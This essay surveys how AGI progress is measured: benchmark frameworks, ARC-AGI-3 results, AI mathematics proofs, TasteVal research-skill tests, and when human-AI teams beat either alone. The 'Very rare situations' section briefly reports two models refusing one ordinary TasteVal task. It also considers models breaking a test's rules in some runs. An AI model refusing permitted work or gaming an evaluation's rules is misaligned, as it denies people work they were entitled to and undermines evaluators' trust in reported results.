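The largest gap was long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information, keep it and use it later. A model holds its instructions and documents in a context window, the text it can take in at once, and the model itself is unchanged when the session ends. Users work around this by reloading the information, for example by giving the model a program's entire code at the start of each job. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that this one is expensive and fails on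 tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience, and they suggest adding a component that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it works.

They also warn that a system could score 90 overall with a zero for memory storage and be useless for work that builds from one day to the next, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They admit that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. Counting only the four academic abilities would put GPT-5 at 90 per cent, and counting only the other six would put it at 35.

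These figures are out of date. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out, Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, although OpenAI and its competitors had since released several generations of models. Early in 2026, Todd guessed in *Do we already have AGI?* that GPT-5.4 would do better if it worked as an agent, especially on memory, but doubted that it would get full marks on every ability.

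### A profile instead of a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind researchers in March 2026, sets out a similar scheme but does not add up the scores. It lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech, movements or actions on a computer), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. It treats the other two, problem solving and social cognition, as composite because each draws on several basic faculties.

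Hendrycks and colleagues leave bodily skill off their list and give speed a tenth of the score. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind include movement under generation and want testers to measure speed separately, since it depends partly on hardware and network connections. A slow system that could steer a robot would therefore look better on DeepMind's list.

Their protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They keep these tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent party checks the tasks. Testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of people. Finally, they calculate what share of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. For example, a system might outperform 90 per cent of people at reasoning and 20 per cent at attention.

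The sample should represent all adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. Todd notes that DeepMind's 2023 scheme compared AI with skilled people. A typical adult is easier to match at accounting than a typical accountant, so a system could look more advanced under the 2026 scheme than under the 2023 one without having improved.

According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real work, while a system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many settings. They do not set a pass mark for AGI.

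Judging by the median on every faculty can reverse a verdict based on the average. Suppose that system A outperforms everyone in the sample on seven faculties and nobody on the other three. Its average is

(7 × 100 + 3 × 0) / 10 = 70.

System B outperforms 55 per cent of people on every faculty, so its average is 55. System A has a much higher average, but only B is above the median on all ten faculties. If A's three zeros were in learning, memory and attention, it might prove a difficult theorem but not remember the next day that it had been asked to.

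Most adults would fail the median rule. If the ten faculties were unrelated, a person's chance of being above the median on all of them would be 1 in 1,024. Human abilities are correlated, though, and with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, about the average for mental tests, the chance rises to 1 in 11 if scores follow a normal distribution. The roughly ten in eleven adults who failed would fall short on five or six faculties on average. Yet someone at the 40th percentile for attention can still hold down a job, so a profile needs to show how far below the median a system falls, as well as whether it does.

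Burnell and colleagues profiled three hypothetical systems. They scored no real model, and thought existing tests were not good enough. In the announcement on Google's blog, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) said the largest gaps in testing were in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five faculties, and planned to announce the winners on 1 June. Testers would still need a human sample for each task before they could profile a real model.

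### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI series of puzzles tests learning to some extent. Chollet based it on his view that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest version, which the foundation launched in March 2026. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player tries an action, sees what changes, forms a theory of how the game works, guesses the goal and plans how to reach it. The games use no language and need no outside knowledge.

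This is close to what the Brooklyn student did when she joined an unfamiliar card game after a few hands, and to what Licklider meant by people programming themselves contingently.

The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. For each level of each game, it took the median number of actions among only the people who finished. People can solve every game in the set.

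The best AI models could hardly play the games in ARC-AGI-3 when the test was new. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In one common failure, a model correctly worked out what a single action did, then built a false theory of the whole game around it. About four months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent in one of the foundation's two test setups. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the newest scores, which the foundation released on 4 December.

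| Model | Standard setup | Setup with the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | 0.43% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | |

#### What the two setups show about memory

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, the developer's software also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with notes alone and 98.6 per cent with the memory features. With no extra reasoning, it scored 35.2 and 96.7 per cent, so reasoning effort made little difference when the memory features were on.

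OpenAI had already seen this with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 solved all six levels with the memory features switched on, so some of the earlier failures probably came from forgetting rather than an inability to work out the rules.

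GPT-6 Astra also built its own tools when it could write and run programs. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find its way. It then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and another that checked its predictions against what happened.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard while running on a single graphics processor without internet access. Its agents try a few actions at a time and record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. They learn on the job, but their learning does not last in the way a person's does. Frieder trained no parameters on the test games, so the agents learn about a game only through the context window and these files, and without the files the next attempt would start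 from nothing.

Whether such files count as memory depends on the framework. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so an agent that looks up last week's notes and acts on them correctly would get credit. They accept the awkward consequence that a model seems more intelligent with better software around it, much as a person might with a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues regard searching stored documents as another contortion that can't replace memory within the system itself. The difference may not matter to a user who only wants the agent to remember her instructions, but it would matter to someone who expected the agent to get better at the job over a year, because an agent that works from notes gains only what it wrote down and can find again.

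#### How far the result reaches

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines could finish the games. However, the 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000, enough to pay the foundation's human testers for more than a thousand games, including a $5 bonus for each one they finished.

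ARC Prize said in March that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it held to this in September. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike a task such as running a school. The scores also can't show how much developers had trained their models on similar games. Even so, models now do better than most people at a test designed to be easy for people and hard for machines.

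AI systems now also score highly on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, which uses visual puzzles. The winning score in the foundation's yearly competition rose from 24.03 per cent to 91.25 per cent in one year. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### The Epoch index and real work

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported an overall score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Scores can change later, and by October Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed Fable 5.1 at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*. In November Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it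 a week later.

These differences between subjects are small compared with those between the zeros and tens in GPT-5's profile, partly because the index can only include abilities that someone has built a test for, and developers work hard on the tests that everyone reports. The index also compares models with one another, so a score of 174 does not show how a model compares with a person.

Epoch AI has tried to make that comparison on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give three reasons why benchmarks overstate what AI can do in a job. Benchmark makers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, without reference to people. They favour tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train models for the test.

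Hong and colleagues gave six models 11 tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would judge a colleague's. The models had to gather context and use tools. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of the two next-generation models at the top of the index met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and the judges were assessing models that could replace them. But they did hold the models to a human standard, which the index lacks.

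### The case that human-level generality has arrived

In February 2026 two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in the journal *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from a common definition, which Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) quotes: the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They concluded that "by reasonable standards" such systems now exist, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

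Chen and colleagues consider three levels of evidence, which Johnson describes in the University of California's account of the article. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, including gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think language models have reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would be unfair because very few people reach it.

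Events since February have strengthened this part of their case. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Proving it is well beyond what anyone expects of an ordinary intelligent person.

Chen and colleagues say they judge machines the way people judge one another. People call a new colleague intelligent without checking that she can remember last week, which is reasonable because almost everyone who can solve doctoral-level problems can do that too. Skill at chess was likewise a sign of broader ability in people, but not in Deep Blue. The evidence of breadth is much stronger for language models than it was for Deep Blue, because users can directly see them succeed in hundreds of subjects. But that success doesn't show that they have abilities no olympiad tests, such as learning over months.

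### The case against

Some critics object that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence. In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argued that the known mechanism by which a language model generates text is enough to explain its behaviour, so there is no need to infer understanding or intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would take behaviour that the mechanism could not fully explain. A reader of Leiter Reports raised the related, older objection that a look-up table with a stored reply to every possible conversation could in principle talk as well as a person, yet few would call it intelligent.

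Vannacci's requirement seems too strong. Engineers can in principle explain everything a computer does by its mechanism, so no computer could meet the requirement, however capable. The look-up table is a better objection, but no such table could exist in practice, and a table of only the games its maker knew would fail at a new game. Neither objection shows that there are tasks AI systems cannot do.

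Todd accepts that current AI is superhuman in some areas, but he wrote early in 2026 that it was still worse than almost everyone at certain tasks. His examples included organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, dealing with customers trying to cheat a vending-machine business, and learning from experience that no longer fitted in the context window. He compared AI with skilled people because employers do not hire at random.

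Part of this list quickly became outdated. Todd also said that leading models could not match children at *Pokémon*, but by July OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. A list of current failures is therefore weak evidence of what models will fail at next year. The limits on lasting learning have changed less, because better note-keeping software has hidden them without removing them.

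Physical tasks are harder to assess, since most of these measurements omit them. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Todd observed that AI could not pilot a drone or make a sandwich. Licklider's list of human contributions was also almost entirely mental, so a machine could do everything on it and still be unable to do simple physical tasks.

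In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, came closer to Chen and colleagues' view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). He asked whether Claude Fable 5.2 was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He answered "almost", and called it a jagged form of AGI. He noted that the remaining gaps were harder to describe because they were no longer simple mistakes or invented facts. He pointed out that his definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

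### Which people, and which tasks

The different verdicts come largely from different baselines.

| Source | People in the comparison | Tasks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | An individual person, judged as people judge one another | Almost all cognitive tasks | Arrived |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten mental abilities | GPT-5 at 57 out of 100 |
| Burnell and colleagues | A representative sample of adults with secondary education | Ten faculties, including movement | No model scored |
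| ARC Prize | The median player who finished each level | Unfamiliar games | Ahead of people, but not AGI |
| Hong and colleagues | Epoch AI's employees | 11 work tasks | Not yet |
| Todd | Skilled people | Most cognitive tasks | Not yet |
| Mollick | Most human experts | Most intellectual tasks on a computer | Almost |

Chen and colleagues look at the breadth of what one mind can do, and by that measure a language model is ahead of any individual. Nobody alive can translate forty languages, diagnose rare diseases and win a gold medal in mathematics. Todd and Hong look at whether an employer could give the system a job, which would require it to be good enough at every skill the job needs.

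A leading model could answer almost any written question about patients' conditions better than a nurse in her first week on a new ward. By Friday, though, the nurse knows which patient hides his tablets, which doctor prefers a phone call and why the spare key is not where the manual says it is, and she learned most of this without deciding to write it down. An AI agent on the same ward might have recorded some of it and might find the right note when it mattered. Whether the agent covers as much of human cognition as the nurse depends on how often that happens, and none of the scores above measures it.

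## Can machines now do the work Licklider reserved for people?

Tests of broad ability do not show whether an AI system can do the specific tasks Licklider reserved for people. In the partnership he proposed, people would remember relevant work, form hypotheses, choose what to try, judge the results, deal with very unlikely events and set the goals. By late 2026, AI systems could do some of these tasks as well as experts or better, but the evidence on others was limited.

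### Remembering relevant work

Licklider thought computers could remember some relevant work because, as he noted, theorem-proving programs already found precedents in their own experience. But a computer in 1960 could not hold a library, so people had to do most of the remembering.

Modern language models have learned from a large part of the scientific literature, and recent mathematics suggests that they can find relevant results and techniques in it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes an AI proof that started where one of his papers had stopped. It got past the limits of his method with techniques that he thought operator theorists and functional analysts probably knew "in some collective fashion". To do the same, a person would have needed to know Yuen's paper and which specialists in other fields to ask.

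Other AI proofs also combine existing methods. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) singles out a 199-page paper on the function that determines how regularly prime numbers are spaced. That paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

These examples are all successes. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it produced a result on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results, so outsiders cannot tell how often it missed a paper that would have helped.

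### Forming hypotheses

*rTaste* (2026) tested whether leading models could propose good small experiments after reading a recent paper. Most of the proposed experiments were sound, but most either tested the paper's own claims or extended it in a way many researchers would have suggested. Few opened a new direction. Such experiments are still useful, because a model can check a new paper's claims for a few dollars each.

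Experts may not be much more original than the models when they work under similar limits. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) sorted 540 of the models' final submissions in *TasteVal*, a test of research skill in AI development, by how new they were. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, "Composed" ones combined published parts largely unchanged, "Modified" ones altered the structure of at least one part, and "Invented" ones contained a part that did not exist in the literature. Jaffe and Sherburn found nothing Invented among these submissions or about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

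They found none among the human experts' submissions either. Of those, 20 per cent were Tuned, 72 per cent Composed and 8 per cent Modified. An AI model did the sorting, and a few days on a set task probably does not encourage much invention. Still, the results give no sign that people had a kind of idea the models lacked.

### Seven hours a week

Licklider estimated in 1957 that 85 per cent of his thinking time went into getting ready to think. Codreanu and colleagues (*AI in Science: Early Insights*, 2026) asked 637 American and British scientists how AI had changed their work. On average, they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week.

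In a 40-hour week, Licklider's proportion would mean 34 hours of preparation. Saving seven of them would cut preparation by about a fifth and reduce the week's work to 33 hours. That is a speedup of about 1.2 times, compared with a maximum of 6.7 if all preparation were eliminated. The comparison is rough because the scientists estimated their own savings and some of the saved time may have come from work other than preparation. Google, which sells AI systems, also took part in the study.

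About 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. A chemist who used to have three ideas a month and time to test two may now have ten ideas and time to test three. She gets more done, but she has to reject seven ideas without testing them, so picking the right three matters more.

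### Choosing what to try

TasteVal measures how well a researcher makes such choices on eight tasks from AI development, such as selecting training data or adapting an existing model. The researcher, who can be a person or a model, describes an experiment to a separate AI coder, which writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The researcher then chooses the next experiment. They have 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor and 120 hours overall. Since everyone uses the same coder, differences in score should come mainly from how well researchers choose experiments and interpret results.

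Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models.

A model's score is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the computing time the model needed to match it. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, as if it had matched an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. Its uncertainty range is 1.15 to 4.37, so it may be only slightly ahead of the best experts or more than four times as efficient. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Opus 5.5's runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' runs cost $9,123, including their pay.

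The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no sign of speeding up. Lately the models have improved much faster at reaching an expert's result than at going beyond it.

Licklider would probably have been surprised to see a machine directing the inquiry and people providing the standard of comparison. But Jaffe and Sherburn, not the models, wrote each task and decided what counted as a good score. They point out that choosing problems worth solving is a large part of research skill that TasteVal leaves out.

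### An old problem about matrices

Research on matrix multiplication shows more clearly how people and machines divide the work. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The obvious way to multiply two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81. By 2024 other researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.371, and many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

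On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 2.25. Ignoring constant factors, that means about a billion steps for tables with 10,000 rows, compared with a trillion for the obvious method and a hundred million if the exponent had been 2.

People chose the problem, in the sense that mathematicians had been working on it for more than fifty years. OpenAI said it had given its model about 4,000 problems before the October release, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Its staff very probably gave the model the matrix problem too, either directly or as part of a list. They may have contributed little after that. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single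 AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average amount of computing used at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

An internal OpenAI model found the idea. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the proof works by contradiction. If a matrix multiplication method had an exponent below 9/4, it could repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether all the items in a list are different. But a separate argument shows that these networks cannot become that small, so no such method exists.

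The earlier half of the result, that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, came from OpenAI in October, and several mathematicians have since given other proofs. Three of them, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, also showed that this kind of argument cannot give an exponent below 9/4. The November proof showed that no other method can either.

Computers did most of the checking. OpenAI wrote the proof of the exponent in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes how the site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the whole proof and ran it through two checking programs, both of which accepted it. A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement means what mathematicians mean by the exponent. Maier read the statement and found it short and readable.

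This kind of checking matters because the models make mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers and repaired fourteen others. Maier notes that the withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs and that a sign error caused the withdrawals.

### Judging results

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but most research has no equivalent. Suppose a new way of training a model scores 72 and the old way scored 71. If repeated runs of the old way, with different random starting values, score anywhere from 69 to 73, the extra point could be chance. In TasteVal, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn concluded that models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant.

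Some of this may be habit. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for an experiment to finish, it often wrote down predictions in advance and listed the results that would make it stop. Its measured efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the uncertainty is wide enough that there may have been no gain.

A researcher also has to judge which results matter. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the matrix proof contained a second discovery that nobody at OpenAI had noticed. Two outside mathematicians spotted it after reading the paper. The step about networks also sets a minimum size for circuits that test whether all the items in a list are different. This minimum grows faster than the list, whereas every earlier minimum for problems of this kind grew only in proportion to it.

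This shows that people were still useful for judging the proof's importance, but not that the model was unable to judge it. The model's task was to find the exponent, and the network result was a step on the way. If someone had asked it what else followed from the proof, it might have given the same answer as the two mathematicians.

People also did some of the judging for an earlier set of AI answers to First Proof, a mathematics challenge. For some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts for OpenAI to present.

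### Work that is hard to check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. This would explain why AI can prove famous theorems but remains a less certain judge of research. Developers can train a model on millions of problems if a program can mark the answers, but they can't train it this way to judge which line of research is worth ten years of work.

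TasteVal offers a small test of this idea. In the normal version, researchers can see a score for each submission. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also made a version in which the models knew that a score existed but not how it was calculated, so the models had to invent their own ways of measuring progress.

| Model | Score visible | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
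| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Hiding the score cut both models' efficiency by at least half, though with only four tasks the drops are not statistically significant. The experts did not attempt the harder version, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done.

Whether the gap in the table widens over time depends partly on whether one measures it as a ratio or as a difference. The ratio does not widen, since efficiency rose eightfold from the older model to the newer one with the score visible and about ninefold with it hidden. If efficiency keeps doubling every three months, a model that loses half of it is about three months behind. The difference between the two columns, however, grew from 0.08 to 0.58.

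Even the harder version had a score, though, and much real research has none. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from experienced AI safety researchers' preferences between research proposals. Agreement on such questions is hard to get, so Anthropic looked for cases where people agreed. It still estimated that researchers would agree with the test's answers only 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When a model disagrees with the answers on a test like this, it is hard to tell whether the model's judgment is poor or just different. So a lack of evidence that AI does open-ended work well is not strong evidence that it does such work badly.

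The line between the two kinds of work also moves. Long proofs used to be difficult to verify because specialists had to spend months reading them. Lean now lets a program check much of mathematics.

### Very rare situations

Licklider left unlikely events to people because nobody would have written a routine for them. Modern AI systems do not need a separate routine for each event, so his reason no longer applies in its original form. GPT-6 Astra played unfamiliar games without instructions more efficiently than most people, which suggests that some systems can handle situations their makers did not foresee.

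But the games do not test whether a player can notice that a situation is new, because the player already knows that the game is new. In a control room, a rare fault may look almost exactly like a common one, and the operator has to notice the difference before she can respond.

Ordinary AI testing is also poorly suited to rare events. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a tester would need to see it handle about 30,000 typical cases without a failure. Most research tests are far smaller. An auditing program found that none of Claude Opus 5.5's final submissions in TasteVal had broken the rules, but there were only 42 runs. A system that broke the rules in 7 per cent of runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of 42 clean runs.

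Testers can create rare events in a simulator, which is much quicker than waiting for them. But they can create only the events they think of, and Licklider wanted a person there to handle the others.

AI systems also sometimes stop when a person would carry on. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn had to compare them on the other seven. Programs in Licklider's time similarly halted at any case the programmer had not foreseen. In both situations someone else has to take over, so it seems premature to remove the person from a job where stopping would be dangerous.

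### One researcher and one model

Most of OpenAI's October results involved little cooperation, but a result from July was closer to what Licklider had in mind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and nobody was using it yet. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

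Licklider thought the partnership would let people attempt things too laborious to try alone, and this case fits his hope. But one success can't show how often such partnerships work or how much the researcher added.

People have also improved on results that a machine found first. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly the same distance apart. According to OpenAI, the proof showed that the number could grow faster than Erdős had thought, with an exponent larger by a fixed amount that the proof did not specify. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that this amount could be 0.014.

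### Setting goals

People set the goals in all of these cases, though machines might have been able to. Leech and colleagues mention a list of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI systems ranked as most important, and OpenAI's October release included apparent proofs of 90 of them. A company could let a model draw up such a list and work through it in whatever order the model chose.

Cheap computing has also made the choice of mathematical problems less important. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about the same, trying all 4,000 problems would have cost $400,000 to $4 million. A mathematician with thirty working years has to choose her problems carefully, but a company that can try thousands at once has much less need to. The choice matters more in medicine, where testing one drug can take years.

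People do some of these jobs because machines still do them worse, and others because they want to. A hospital may have a doctor check an AI system's reading of a scan because the doctor catches some of its mistakes. If the system improved until she caught none, that reason would disappear. But a patient decides whether to have a risky operation because it is her body, and she would still have the right to decide even if her doctor or a machine could predict the outcome perfectly.

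Licklider did not separate these reasons when he wrote that people would set the goals. His phrase "at least in the early years" suggests that he was thinking mainly about what machines could do. The HAWK case involved both reasons. A machine helped find the weakness, and the designers withdrew their proposal the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). A model could have recommended withdrawal, but the decision belonged to the designers.

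Mathematicians also want to understand their subject, and a correct proof from a machine does not give them that understanding. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, now assumes that proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic are correct unless he learns otherwise, but he thinks people may need years to understand them. Yuen also presumed that the proof extending his work was right, but found the model's account of its reasoning "interesting but opaque". OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences where people can study what its models have proved.

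## When do a person and an AI do better together than either alone?

Licklider hoped that people and computers working closely together would think as no human brain had ever thought, and process data as no machine of his time could. A team can do one without the other. For example, a doctor may diagnose more accurately with an AI system than without it, but if the AI is even more accurate on its own, her hospital would get better diagnoses by using the AI alone. Complementarity is when a human and an AI do better together than either would alone. Many researchers call this "synergy", and use "augmentation" when the team does better than the person alone.

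### How often the person has to be right

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each say whether a scan shows a fracture. The doctor is right on 80 per cent of scans (*h* = 0.8) and the AI on 90 per cent (*a* = 0.9). Assume their errors are independent, meaning that the doctor is no more likely than usual to be wrong on the scans the AI gets wrong. Out of 1,000 scans, both will be right on about 720, only the AI on about 180, only the doctor on about 80, and neither on about 20.

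When they agree, the team keeps the answer, which gives it 720 correct answers. On the 260 scans where they disagree, one of them must be right, because the answer can only be yes or no, and the doctor decides whose answer to use. If she always gave way to the AI, the team would get 720 + 180 = 900 scans right, exactly as many as the AI alone. To beat the AI, she has to settle more than 180 of the 260 disagreements correctly, or about 69 per cent. In general, the share she settles correctly must be greater than

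*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

which is the chance that only the AI is right, divided by the chance that the two disagree.

Beating the doctor alone is much easier than beating the AI alone. On her own she gets 800 scans right, including 80 of the 260 on which she and the AI disagree, so the team beats her if she settles more than 80 of those disagreements correctly, or about 31 per cent. If she tossed a coin at every disagreement, she would get 850 scans right on average, which is more than she gets alone but fewer than the AI gets alone.

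Now suppose the AI is right 98 per cent of the time. It and the doctor disagree on 212 scans, and the AI is right on 196 of those, so she has to settle about 92 per cent of them correctly to match the AI alone. Even if she settled every one correctly, she would add only 16 correct answers to the AI's 980. If she settled 80 per cent correctly, she would lose 26 scans, whereas with the weaker AI she would have gained 28. As the AI improves, she has fewer of its errors to correct and more chances to overrule it when it is right.

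Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, put the same condition in terms of overrides. Suppose a doctor and an AI keep any answer they agree on. If she follows the AI when they disagree, the result is the same as the AI's alone. The score changes only when she overrules the AI, rising by one if she is right and falling by one if she is wrong. So the team beats a more accurate AI if she is right in more than half of her overrides, whether or not her errors and the AI's are independent.

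The "more than half" and 92 per cent conditions are equivalent, although the first sounds much easier to meet. With the 98 per cent AI, the doctor is wrong in 196 of the 212 disagreements, so she has to accept the AI's answer in nearly all of them, including many in which she feels fairly sure of her own. If she overruled the AI on 15 scans and was right on 10, the team would get 985 scans right.

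A hospital could also have a doctor and the AI judge each scan separately, and ask a second doctor to decide when they differ. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) examines this kind of rule. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and each doctor 80 per cent, the rule would get 928 of 1,000 scans right, compared with 896 for a majority vote of three such doctors. By the formula above, it would beat the AI alone unless the AI was right more than about 94 per cent of the time. But the scans on which the first doctor and the AI disagree tend to be difficult, so the second doctor would probably be right less than 80 per cent of the time on them.

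### When both make the same mistakes

It is optimistic to assume that the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent, because a blurred scan is hard for anyone to read, and an AI that learned from doctors' reports may have learned some of their mistakes. The table keeps the doctor's accuracy at 80 per cent and the AI's at 90 per cent, and changes only how many of the 1,000 scans both get wrong.

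| Both wrong | Only AI right | Only doctor right | Disagreements she must settle correctly | Best possible team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | More than 67% | 1,000 |
| 20 (independent errors) | 180 | 80 | More than 69% | 980 |
| 60 | 140 | 40 | More than 78% | 940 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | Cannot beat the AI | 900 |

In the last row, the doctor is wrong on every scan that the AI gets wrong. She still gets 800 right, but no way of choosing between their answers could do better than the AI alone. Her contribution depends on how often she is right when the AI is wrong, which her overall accuracy doesn't measure.

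Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, measured how closely the errors in human forecasts correlate with those of GPT-5 and its smaller version. The correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, but only 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social-science experiments. They then tried prompts that told the models to argue against the obvious answer or to find what people had missed. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task made the errors negatively correlated. In that case, combining human and model forecasts gave about 6 per cent less error than the best forecast from the human predictions alone.

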